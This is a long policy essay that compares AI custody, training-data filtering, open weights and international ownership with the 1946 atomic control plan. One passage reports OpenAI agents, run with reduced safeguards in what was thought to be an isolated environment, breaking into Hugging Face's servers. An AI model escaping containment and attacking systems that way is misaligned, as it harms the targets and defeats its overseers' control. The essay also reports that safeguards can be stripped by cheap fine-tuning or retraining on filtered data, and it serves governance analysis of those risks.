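In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models against some of the documents that a filter discards. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on medical text, which made the model worse at predicting it. To bring the largest model, with about a billion weights, up to the level of an unfiltered one on medical papers, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of such papers, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. This is a twentyfold improvement, but 2.09 million tokens is only as much text as fifteen or twenty novels, and about 0.01% of the model's training text.

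Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, studied protein language models, which are closer to the actual danger. These models learn from protein sequences as other language models learn from text, and biologists use them to predict what a mutation will do. Developers usually publish the weights. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data, and the filter was very selective. As the models grew from 8 million weights to 3 billion, the filtered ones gained only about a third of the usual improvement in predicting the effects of viral mutations, but 99 per cent of the improvement for other proteins. The researchers then retrained the filtered models on the missing proteins, which are mostly in public databases. This restored the lost performance for less than 80 dollars, even for the largest model.

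These studies disagree less than they seem to, because they judge filtering by different measures. O'Brien and colleagues compare it with circuit breaking and find that filtering resists retraining far better. Maiwald and colleagues measure the cost of undoing it in dollars and find that cost low. Both sets of attacks needed roughly a day of computing or less on one or two processors, whereas the 1946 scientists expected that a country would need months to reverse denaturing, even with its plants ready. For models of this size, filtering is therefore a form of denaturing, but a weak one against anyone who has the data.

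Filtering might be a stronger safeguard in a large model. In the protein experiments, recovery required more resources as model size increased, and Beam, with 501.3 billion weights, is more than 70 times as large as any model in these studies. Maiwald and colleagues nevertheless conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself, and that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data, which is custody in the terms of 1946.

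### Why biology is easier than computer security

In a statement the State Department released in April 1946, scientists explained why denaturing was possible. The properties that made a material useful in a bomb were partly different from those that made it useful in peacetime, so one could spoil it for bombs while preserving most of its peacetime usefulness.

Biology has something similar. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering a model's training text works on precise knowledge, which the model can get only from a small part of that text, but not on general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. Facts about how to make a virus spread more easily are knowledge of this kind, and a student revising for an exam or a doctor writing to a patient will rarely need them.

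Filtering still does not cleanly separate dangerous knowledge from useful knowledge. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), notes that manufacturing vaccines and developing biological weapons require overlapping knowledge. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes developers as choosing between leaving in some dangerous text and throwing out some useful text. Its strict filter for removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia also removed the articles on medicine, chemistry and the earth sciences. Better methods reduce the damage. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, the effect on biology questions was about a seventh of the effect on medical ones. But specialists such as vaccine researchers will lose the most from a filtered model, and they have some of the best reasons to want its help.

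In computer security, defense and attack require mostly the same skills. To repair a program, a defender has to find the flaw, work out what triggers it and often demonstrate it before anyone will believe them. An attacker does the same work up to that point. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that the ability to find vulnerabilities quickly also lets defenders patch them first. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reviewed 113 AI systems built for security work and classed 60 as offensive or usable for both purposes.

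Filtering is unlikely to separate dangerous abilities from useful ones. Even if a developer removed every hacking manual from the training data, a model that understands code well enough to correct it could probably also break it. Removing that ability would mean removing much of what the model knows about programming, which is a large part of what customers pay for. Some of the danger also comes from the software built around a model. The survey describes a system that assigned different kinds of website flaw to specialised AI agents and did up to 4.3 times better on previously unknown flaws than earlier single-agent methods. Someone could build such a system around a filtered model.

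Filters on the provider's servers face a similar problem. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) points out that an attacker and a person investigating an attack can submit exactly the same malicious code, so a filter can't distinguish between them from the code alone. Hugging Face ran into this problem in July 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI broke into its servers. The company's staff asked commercial models to analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the staff used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. One incident can't establish how often commercial models fail defenders, but it helps explain why providers now vet customers for this work, since knowing who the customer is gives them information that isn't in the code.

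A provider can still restrict a later step by letting the model describe a flaw but not write the code that exploits it. This hinders people who couldn't write the code themselves, but a skilled attacker may need only the description.

### Denatured and in custody

Suppose a provider filtered dangerous biology out of its training data and also kept the weights on its own servers. A customer who got past the classifiers on those servers would reach a model that didn't know the answer. O'Brien and colleagues see this as a reason to filter the training data of closed models too, because classifiers are unlikely to stop every attack. Someone who stole the weights would have to gather the missing text and retrain the model, which wouldn't be necessary with an unfiltered model. The provider might not benefit much from this delay, because it can't use the extra time to respond if it hasn't noticed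 the theft. Under the 1946 plan, the rest of the world would have noticed if a government had seized a plant.

Vetted biologists would need some way to get back the knowledge that filtering removes. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a database that the model may consult only when it is working for trusted users. This makes use of filtering's main weakness, which is that a filtered model can still reason about restricted material when given it. The material never enters the weights, so a thief would have to steal the database as well.

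Roland and colleagues, several of whom work at the company AE Studio and two at Anthropic, designed a model with a large shared core and a small removable module for the restricted knowledge in each sensitive subject. When the model trains on a virology paper, the virology module always learns from it, and the core learns from it only some of the time. When the model trains on ordinary text, the core always learns, and training occasionally includes a module so that the core learns to work with or without it. After training, the provider can switch the virology module on for an approved laboratory and off for everyone else.

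The researchers tested this on a model with 800 million weights and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. One training run did about as well as five separately filtered models, using a fifth of the computing. The design also works better than ordinary filtering when labels are imperfect. With half the training text unlabeled, filtered models scored 0.85 on the subjects meant to be removed and the modular design scored 0.60, where 1 is the level of a model trained on everything.

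The attempts to retrain the model on the missing subjects used only about half a million tokens, and the researchers expect a better-equipped attacker to recover more. The cybersecurity result is also weaker than it sounds, because the test measured how well the model predicted the text of security papers, not whether it could find a flaw in a program. The researchers accept that abilities that overlap heavily may be impossible to separate.

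The complete model would still need the strictest custody, because a thief who copied it would get every module. But the core could be distributed more widely. Roland and colleagues mention publishing it. A provider could also let a customer or a partner state run it on its own premises, on terms much like the 1946 lease. A lessee that broke those terms would still lack the virology module, and to replace it would need to find the missing text and retrain the model.

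## The case for open weights against custody

Filters, refusal training and gaps in the training data protect only one company's model. A customer whom Anthropic refuses can download a model from somebody else, and if that model is good enough, the refusal barely hinders the customer. Some critics conclude that custody is ineffective, because rivals soon publish models as capable as the ones companies hold back. Others think it does harm, because it keeps good tools from defenders and leaves a powerful technology with a few companies.

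### One source of uranium, many sources of models

The consultants of 1946 could answer the charge of ineffectiveness because every route to a bomb began with uranium. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* explains that uranium is the only natural substance that can maintain a chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases neutrons that split others. Thorium is slightly more abundant, but it can be made into bomb material only with a fair amount of uranium. The consultants concluded that absolute control of uranium would be an adequate safeguard for raw materials, and they included thorium in case some uranium leaked out. Both metals occur in high concentrations only under special geological conditions, so the Authority would have had a limited number of places to survey. The consultants wrote that the problem would have been vastly more difficult if atomic energy could have come from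 clay or iron.

AI is closer to clay than to uranium, because some of what goes into it is widely available. A developer needs text, training methods, skilled staff and computing power. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) points out that most of the text comes from the public internet, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek described the methods behind its efficient models in public reports. Later measurements don't support the paper's claim that open models have already caught up with the best closed ones, but it is still true that no company owns the text or the methods.

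Under the 1946 plan, any national uranium mine would have been a violation, and so a warning. Training a rival AI model is lawful, so a new AI laboratory gives no such warning. OpenAI could guard GPT-6 Astra perfectly and still have no control over a model trained by Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing. Even perfect custody by one provider therefore keeps an ability out of general circulation only until someone else publishes a model that has it.

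### How far behind the open models are

Several groups have measured how long that takes. They test an open-weight model, find the earliest closed model that did as well, and count the time between the two releases. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into an index of general ability. Raschka (2026) used a similar index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) concentrated on hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, as did Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a later analysis for Epoch. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) looked at both hacking and general ability in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

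| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | The best available since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
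| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | 64 days |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo (December 2026) | 175 days |

By the summer of 2026, the gap between open and closed models on hacking had narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI measured through most of 2025. Distillation from closed models may be one reason.

The evidence since then is mixed. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap could grow to nine months, because the American government had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and closed providers had made distillation harder. That same month, Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which by Raschka's measure was only about two months behind. The gap looks much wider on the index that Tom's Hardware used, where Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 and the best closed model 65. A lag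 measured at release also grows until the next open model appears, and by 3 December Raschka put this one at 93 days.

A lag of a few months can mean a substantial gap in capability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of the hacking tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four months behind the leader can complete tasks a little over half as long, and a model seven months behind can complete tasks about a third as long.

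Two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than this trend. AISI warns that its figures for GLM-5.2 don't show whether open models will make the same jump. Anthropic expects many other companies to develop Mythos-class models within six to 12 months, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, though some will presumably keep their weights closed.

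### The test of Kimi K3

The most detailed comparison concerns Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026. The British and American institutes tested it together before the weights were public and published their results a week later in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot later released the weights under its own licence, as TechInformed reported.

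One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs websites' programs inside the Chrome browser. The model is told about a flaw and has to turn it into an attack in stages. The early stages include making the program crash, and the last is arbitrary code execution, which means making the target run whatever the attacker wants. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 for GLM-5.2, the previous leader among open models. Kimi K3 did not reach the last stage on any of the flaws, while the best closed models reached it on an average of 20.

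The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. It would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two strongest closed models in earlier tests had done so in six and seven. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

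The network was easier than a real one. It had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately built in a route through it. The testers also gave the model its first foothold. They concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once somebody had got it inside. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability is uncertain because it comes from ExploitBench alone.

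*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) raises another caveat, that the institutes switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards. The results therefore compare what the models can do, not what a stranger can get them to do. A criminal without approved access would first have to get past a closed model's classifiers, so Kimi K3 may already be the better hacking tool for them, even though it is well behind the closed models in ability.

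Other tests suggest open models have caught up unevenly. The security company Irregular, in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, found that Kimi K3 could solve some long attack scenarios on which every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025. The best closed models were still more reliable over a long operation. SC Media reports that in a test by another firm, Semgrep, GLM-5.2 was slightly better than Anthropic's coding tool at spotting one common kind of flaw, at about 17 cents per flaw found. But Semgrep's co-founder Drew Dennison said no open model was close to Mythos at turning flaws into working exploits. If that pattern lasts, it favours defenders, who can often repair a flaw without a finished exploit.

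### What a four-month head start protects

Supporters of custody can accept all these figures and reply that a delay of months is valuable. AISI describes the lag as "preparation time", in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before anyone can download a model with the same abilities.

Suppose approved defenders get a restricted model on 1 March, and another company publishes an open-weight model with the same capabilities on 1 July. In March the maker of a file-transfer program searches its code with the restricted model and finds a serious flaw that has been there for years. The maker issues a repair on 1 April, and a bank installs it that week. A hospital, which tests every update first, has it installed by the end of May. In July an attacker uses the open model to search the old version of the program, finds the flaw and writes an exploit, which fails against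 both the bank and the hospital.

A small clinic has the same program inside a scanner, which the manufacturer updates every October. From July until October, the clinic is exposed to attackers using the open model. It may have been in danger since April, because a skilled attacker can compare the repaired program with the old one and work out what changed. The head start also doesn't help people who use a program whose author has abandoned it or never got access to the restricted model.

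The length of the lag changes who is protected. With a seven-month lag, the open model arrives on 1 October and the clinic is exposed for a few weeks at most. With a 64-day lag, it arrives on 4 May, while the hospital is still testing the update.

Repairs have to continue because each new closed model may find flaws that the last one missed. In October 2026, so many critical flaws came to light, including some in the code-hosting service GitLab, that people began to call the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, cites a report that the people who respond to such emergencies were under strain, and says this looks like the system working. The strain also suggests that a few months may be too short for repairs. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the AI-run attacks seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as default passwords and unpatched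 software. Organisations that ignore repairs they already have will gain little from getting new ones early.

A head start is also especially useful in computer security, because a software maker can repair a program and send the new version to every user, which nobody can do for the human immune system. If a model's danger were biological, four months would help only to the extent that governments could use the time to prepare vaccines, tests or controls on laboratory supplies. AISI cautions that its measurements of the lag in hacking are not evidence about other abilities.

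A head start can also be part of a plan for eventual release. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes that American companies publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. In return, the companies would get antitrust protection when they cooperate on security. Custody would be temporary for models that passed the evaluations.

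### The argument that custody does harm

The political dispute intensified in the same month as the Kimi K3 assessment. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, less than a week after Kimi K3 appeared, the White House stepped up its accusations of improper distillation by Chinese companies and hinted that it might ban American companies from using Chinese models. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, then posted an open letter against restrictions on open models. Google and OpenAI signed a day later, and by the weekend the letter had 235 signatories.

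The signatories accepted that open models carry "real and distinct risks", CBS News reported, but argued that prohibition was the wrong response. They wrote that open models let more people find and repair flaws, and that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote a few days later that he disagreed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and thought the opposite at least as likely. Both sides had commercial reasons for their positions, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

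Supporters of open models could point to Hugging Face, whose staff had just used GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents after closed models refused to help. *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (International Business Times, 2026) noted that a Chinese model had helped contain an attack by American ones while politicians in Washington were discussing how to limit Chinese models. The attacking models were closed and in OpenAI's custody at the time. OpenAI had been running them with reduced safeguards in what it believed was an isolated test environment. Keeping the weights secure did not prevent the attack, because the company had failed to contain what the models did.

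The refusals are weaker evidence against custody itself. A provider that had already vetted Hugging Face could have lifted the filters for its staff. But a company can't predict when it will need this, and it can't wait for approval in the middle of an attack. An open model on the company's own machines is available at once and lets the company keep the evidence private. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic, replies there that this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The hospital and the clinic in the example above would have that problem whether their tools were open or closed.

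Naam (2026) argues more broadly, in *Plural AI*, that the concentration of power over AI is a greater danger than its spread. Ramez Naam is a technologist and novelist who was born in Egypt under a dictatorship. He puts AI in the same category as the printing press and the internet, not nuclear weapons. He cites Pope Alexander VI, who warned in 1501 that printing could spread serious evils as well as useful books, and concluded that the Church had to keep full control of the presses. Naam thinks the Pope had reason to fear for the Church's power, but not for the world.

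Much of Naam's argument is compatible with API access. He says competition between several closed companies is already much less risky than one dominant laboratory, and that open weights reduce the risk further. He also expects attackers to have the advantage in the near term and defenders in the long term, which is close to AISI's reason for valuing a head start. He would change his mind if he believed an AI model by itself could pose a real risk of human extinction. The disagreement is therefore mostly about the most harm one person with one copy of a model could do. A single printing press can do only limited damage before others answer it in print, but if a model could help someone start a pandemic, a thousand well-meaning people with the same model might not be able to undo the harm.

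### Chips as the thing to control

In *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), Vinicius Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, gives a different reason to doubt custody. He argues that if governments restrict open models without offering an alternative, people will go on using AI where nobody can watch them. They will run models on smuggled chips, use tools their employers have banned, or turn to providers outside Western regulation. He cites an American case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using prohibited AI tools.

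The evidence shows that people evade restrictions, but not that closed weights make anyone less safe. The banned tools in the survey were public AI services, and the smuggling case is a warning about chip controls, which Gomes recommends.

Gomes also argues that keeping weights closed doesn't address the real weakness, which is that further training removes safeguards. He cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safeguards from a closed OpenAI model for less than 20 cents, using ten examples and the company's own fine-tuning service. This is a serious problem for any provider that sells fine-tuning, but the provider can inspect the examples, refuse the job or close the service. Nobody can do these things once the model is on someone else's computer.

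His best-known comparison is that weights "resemble encryption more than centrifuges". Governments can trace centrifuges, which separate uranium isotopes, because they are physical objects. In the 1990s the American government tried to restrict the export of strong encryption and failed, because software is easy to copy. The comparison is convincing for weights that a developer has already published, but weaker for weights still on a provider's servers, because an outsider can't copy a file without first getting access to it.

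Since copying is so hard to stop, Gomes would control the computing hardware instead. Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium in the 1946 plan, because they are physical, a few companies make them, and large models are of little use without them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, take up about 1.56 terabytes and need 64 or more specialised chips to run. Anyone may download the model, but most people would have to rent a data centre to use it, and its owner could ask who they were and what they were doing. Defenders of custody can therefore also reply that publishing a very large model does not put it beyond all supervision.

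The supervision would have to cover many companies in many countries, and any one of them could draw customers from the others by asking fewer questions. An attacker would not need to rent much computing power. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far. Developers also publish smaller models and compressed versions that run on ordinary computers, and these will probably acquire some of the abilities that only the largest models have now.

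Gomes proposes to build the checks into the chips. A design called FlexHEG would add a tamper-proof enclosure and a processor that enforces rules on how the chip is used. He suggests three rules to start with:

- Chips would keep a signed record of any training run above a certain size.
- The most capable models would run only on registered installations, so that an unauthorised copy would not work.
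- Chips would report to a licensing authority at intervals, and would lose some of their abilities if they failed to do so.

Older chips have none of these features and will keep working for years. Gomes points out that the treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals also allowed a long transition. But a model published during the transition could run on the old chips for as long as they lasted. Substitutes for the controlled chips may also appear, although none could for uranium. Tom's Hardware reported in November that Z.ai had allegedly delayed new models because it could not get enough advanced chips, which suggests limits on chips have an effect. It also reported that DeepSeek was moving its software to chips made by Huawei, a Chinese company.

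The second rule is hard to reconcile with open weights, because people can't freely download, run and modify a model that runs only on registered installations. For the most capable models, Gomes therefore ends up close to custody, except that whoever sets the rules for the chips would have the control that a provider has now. Gomes recognises that a government could use that control to suppress legitimate research or a competitor. He would require several parties to authorise any decision to slow chips down or revoke their licences, so that no government, company or regulator could do it alone.

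## The case for international rather than company or national custody

Gomes would not let any one government or company control the chips. The consultants of 1946 felt the same way about plants that could make bomb material, and wanted an international body to own them. API access has the same form as their plan, but American companies under American law keep Claude and GPT-6 Astra. Someone can therefore accept that API access is custody and still object to who the custodian is.

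### Why the consultants wanted an international owner

In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants use plutonium to show how rivalry would ruin a system of national plants and inspectors. Suppose a treaty lets each nation run reactors that make plutonium for heat and power but forbids it to put the plutonium in bombs. A nation that keeps the treaty can't be sure its neighbours do, so it has a reason to start a secret bomb project. Its lawful reactor supplies the material. Inspection on the necessary scale would also cause friction. Wu records in *The Baruch Plan* that the consultants expected Americans to find the inspectors as obnoxious as anyone else would.

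If the Authority ran every such reactor, no nation would have to fear its neighbour's, but every plant would still be in some nation's territory. In 1946 all the important ones were in the United States, and the consultants admitted that other nations could rely only on America's peaceful intentions or on secret atomic projects of their own for security. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* therefore proposed that the Authority's charter spread plants and stockpiles among nations to keep a strategic balance. If one nation seized the plants on its territory, the others would have similar plants on theirs. The consultants wanted this protection to work even if the United Nations collapsed. The dangerous plants would be allocated to countries on security grounds, though each country could choose the site within its borders.

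The United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, which negotiated over the American plan, developed the idea further in 1947. As Wu explains, it described ownership as a trust that the agency would exercise for all the signatory states jointly. The Commission also wanted the treaty to set the principles for distributing plants and stockpiles, because their distribution affected world security and the agency should not decide it alone.

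Company custody is close to the arrangement the consultants rejected. Companies in rival countries build the most capable models, each under the law of one state, and everybody else has to trust the company and its government. The present arrangement is looser in one respect, because the rejected one included a treaty and international inspectors. The consultants were worried about states preparing for war, whereas a company wants customers everywhere and has little reason to threaten them. But a company's government can overrule it, as the American order of June 2026 showed.

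### The allied partnership

The proposal closest to the 1946 vocabulary comes from Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a paper that reached the public in July 2025. Haydn Belfield, of the University of Cambridge, describes a partnership between the American government, its democratic allies and the leading Western AI companies. The partners would pool their money to buy the newest chips, build a very large cluster of computers and train a model on it. He then gives two ways to share the model:

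- Users in all the member countries would get API access directly from the partnership, which would keep the weights.
- The partnership would send the weights to licensed companies or public agencies in each member country. These could adapt the model and sell API access at home.

Belfield compares the second option to a central enrichment plant that ships low-enriched uranium to power stations, and to President Eisenhower's later idea of an international bank with custody of fissile material. The licensees would need monitoring so that nobody copies the model or trains it to do dangerous things, just as power stations need monitoring so that nobody diverts the fuel. An international agency for AI, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, could do this.

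The comparison makes the second option, licensing the weights, look safer than it is. A power station that diverted its low-enriched uranium would still need an enrichment plant to make a bomb, but a licensee that broke its terms would already have the complete model. Licensing the weights is therefore like the 1946 lease without the denaturant. The first option, API access, is like selling electricity as it leaves the power station. Belfield sees its advantages as better information security and a lower risk of theft or misuse. Its drawbacks are that members may want the weights themselves and that a nearby data centre can answer requests faster and more efficiently.

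In either case the members would own the project jointly, but the United States would mostly control it. The clusters would be on American soil, and American security agencies would guard them and vet the staff. Belfield expects the American government to make the decisions after notifying or consulting the other members, who could complain or leave. His model is the programme that built the F-35 fighter, in which allies shared the cost and had limited access. The other members would be better off than other nations were in 1946, because they would have a formal part in the project. But the dangerous facilities would again all be in one country, which is what the consultants wanted to end.

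The allies would have some bargaining power because the chip industry depends on them. ASML, a Dutch company, makes essential machines, and TSMC, a Taiwanese one, makes the most advanced chips. Belfield suggests that excluded allies could threaten to start a joint project of their own, but he doubts they would do it because some of them rely on America for their defence.

He compares the partnership with a private project and a purely national one on seven criteria. He ranks the partnership first on five, including legitimacy and safety, second to a national project on security, and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, and he presents them as a contribution to an unsettled debate.

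### A laboratory, a satellite company and a treaty without an owner

People often call such a project a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory. Belfield thinks the name is misleading, because particle physics has few military uses and CERN can safely include rival states. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which he co-wrote, considers several ways for a CERN for AI to give others access to its model and calls the secure transfer of weights "an extremely challenging problem". *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a Frontier AI Collaborative to develop advanced systems and spread their benefits. It leaves open whether such a body could pursue models powerful enough to affect international stability without letting dangerous ones spread.

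Forethought, a research organisation, prefers a commercial precedent, Intelsat, the international organisation that countries founded to build and own the global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* treats it as proof that several countries can jointly build a technology of both commercial and strategic importance. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.) Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives a detailed design, including a draft treaty, but says that many of its specifics are probably wrong.

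The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. It would hire one or more companies to develop the models. Half of its data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. If the technology allowed, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. The leaders of every founding country would also have access to kill switches for the data centres. Both measures are meant to stop the United States from taking over the data centres once AGI exists.

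The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, so it could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or publish its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so America could block them but not force them through. Decrypting the weights would depend on how many founders agree, not on their share of the votes, so six of the other eight founders could apparently unlock the model without American consent. This concession is much larger than one would expect from the voting shares, and an American government would probably resist it.

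The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, published in July 2026, is a scenario and policy recommendation that does not involve an international owner. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 to delay superintelligence (AI smarter than people in every way) until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies in several countries catch up with the leaders. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments would enforce the deal by ordering chip factories to supply only licensed customers. Both governments would also send auditors.

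Plan A relies on inspection of national industries, which the consultants considered hopeless. Unlike the scheme they had in mind, it includes open research, which would let each side see what the other's companies are doing, so inspectors would have to guess less about intentions. It also deliberately creates what it calls "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could presumably destroy the other's data centres if the deal failed. The 1946 plan also involved a kind of strategic balance, but it relied on each nation having similar plants, not on the threat to destroy them.

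The deal would still leave some room for suspicion. The AI Futures Project estimates, as Astral Codex Ten reports, that the two governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. A government that thought its rival was using the rest for a secret project would have the same motive to cheat that worried the consultants.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Where they are | Who decides on access |
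|---|---|---|---|
| Company API | The company and its cloud partners | Data centres the company owns or rents | The company, under its government's law |
| Belfield, central API | The allied partnership | The United States | Mainly the American government |
| Belfield, licensed transfer | The partnership and its licensees | The United States and other member countries | Licensees, on the partnership's terms |
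| Forethought | Nine founders, each with a part of the encrypted weights | Half in the United States, half in other founding countries | Weighted vote, with a two-thirds majority for major decisions |
| AI Futures Project | Presumably each company holds its own | Several countries | Presumably each company, within the limits of the deal |

### What outsiders would get

The 1946 plan offered energy to countries that gave up dangerous plants of their own. Forethought's draft treaty makes a similar offer to countries that don't join. A non-member would be in good standing if it had not attacked a member and had verifiably not trained a very large model without permission. It could then buy API access to the models the project had opened to outsiders, trade in products made with AI, and receive a share of the profits. A country that refused these terms would be excluded from all AI-related trade.

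*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* gives two reasons to share the benefits of AI. One is fairness, since everyone bears some of the risk. The other is that many international agreements work as a deal, such as the Nagoya Protocol, which provides payment for a country's genetic resources. Forethought's offer is mostly a deal, and API access suits it well because the project can stop serving a country that breaks its promise. But a country that accepts will depend on the project for a technology it has agreed not to develop, so it needs some assurance that the project will keep its own promises. Forethought reserves 10 per cent of the shares for countries in good standing, which gives them an income but little influence.

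### Could a host country seize the model?

While drafting the 1946 plan, one of the group imagined a country, Ruritania, breaking its agreement. In the story, which Wu quotes, Ruritania's ruler sends soldiers to remove the Authority's staff and seize a plant that uses denatured material. Even with scientists working for him, he needs about a year to make a bomb. When the other members get no satisfactory answer about their missing inspectors, they go to war with conventional weapons and attack the plant first.

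Now suppose that Ruritania hosts one of an international project's data centres. The soldiers find the weights and the chips that run them in the same building. Unless the project has locked or shut them down in time, the ruler's engineers could have the model working without filters that day. The other members would know what had happened but would not have a year to respond.

The ruler might not need soldiers to take a model, because it could be copied secretly. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by IAPS, a think tank that interviewed 21 security experts, points out that the largest models take up terabytes, which makes them hard to smuggle out unnoticed. But a host government has better opportunities than an ordinary thief, because it may control the building, the cables and some of the staff. If it copied a model secretly, the other members would not get the warning that the consultants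 counted on.

Each of the Authority's plants would have held only part of the world's bomb material, so a country that seized one would have got only that part. But each site that runs an AI model needs the whole model, so spreading the sites across ten countries would create ten places from which someone could steal all of it.

The consultants' main reason for spreading the plants among countries applies to AI models too. If Ruritania seized its copy, the other hosts would still have theirs, so Ruritania would gain a lead only over countries that hosted none. But this balance protects only against a rival getting ahead, and would not help if Ruritania used the model to make a biological weapon or let a criminal group have it.

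Some technical measures could restore part of the delay. Belfield, like Gomes, discusses chips that need regular outside approval to keep working properly. With such chips, Ruritania's data centre would fail soon after the project withheld its approval, even if the soldiers had cut the line to the kill switch, but the ruler could move the weights to ordinary chips if he had enough of them. Encrypting the weights and dividing the key would protect a copy in storage, but a model in use is harder to protect. The threat of losing future models and chips might deter a government that expected to need them, just as the holder of a leased reactor needed more fuel.

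Companies choose sites for different reasons. In a financial model by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a data centre's returns depend more on how soon it can get electricity than on energy prices or taxes. Left to the market, data centres will therefore go where they can connect to the grid soonest, regardless of the effect on the strategic balance. *Special Compute Zones*, from the think tank IFP, argues for keeping the most advanced data centres in the United States, despite offers of cheap power from the Middle East, because American security agencies can protect them from theft. This is a sensible way to protect one company's secrets, but to a country that fears the United States it would sound like the situation in 1946.

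Belfield considered spreading a cluster over several countries but decided against it. Such a cluster would cost more, run less efficiently and be harder to secure, and it would be harder to show a worried rival that no secret training was going on. These reasons apply mainly to training, which works best on machines close together. A project could train in one country and answer requests from several, though each of those countries could then seize a copy of the model.

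### The problem of being outvoted

The Soviet Union's objections to the 1946 plan would apply to most of these designs. Andrei Gromyko, its delegate, called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" and said it would let the control body interfere in a state's internal affairs. The Soviet Union also had few reliable votes in the United Nations, where the majority accepted nearly all of the American plan. Wu says one can only speculate about how much this affected Soviet policy, but a government that expects to be outvoted has an obvious reason not to hand over its most important technology.

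Baruch's demand for punishment without a veto made this worse. The Americans had supported the veto when they negotiated the United Nations Charter, because they did not want their forces sent into action without their consent. The plan's sequence also favoured the United States. The Soviet Union would have had to give up an early attempt at nuclear equality, while the United States kept its bombs until a later stage that it never clearly defined. Less than a month after the talks opened, the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini. Wu criticises the Americans for designing a system to be effective with little thought to whether the Soviet Union could accept it.

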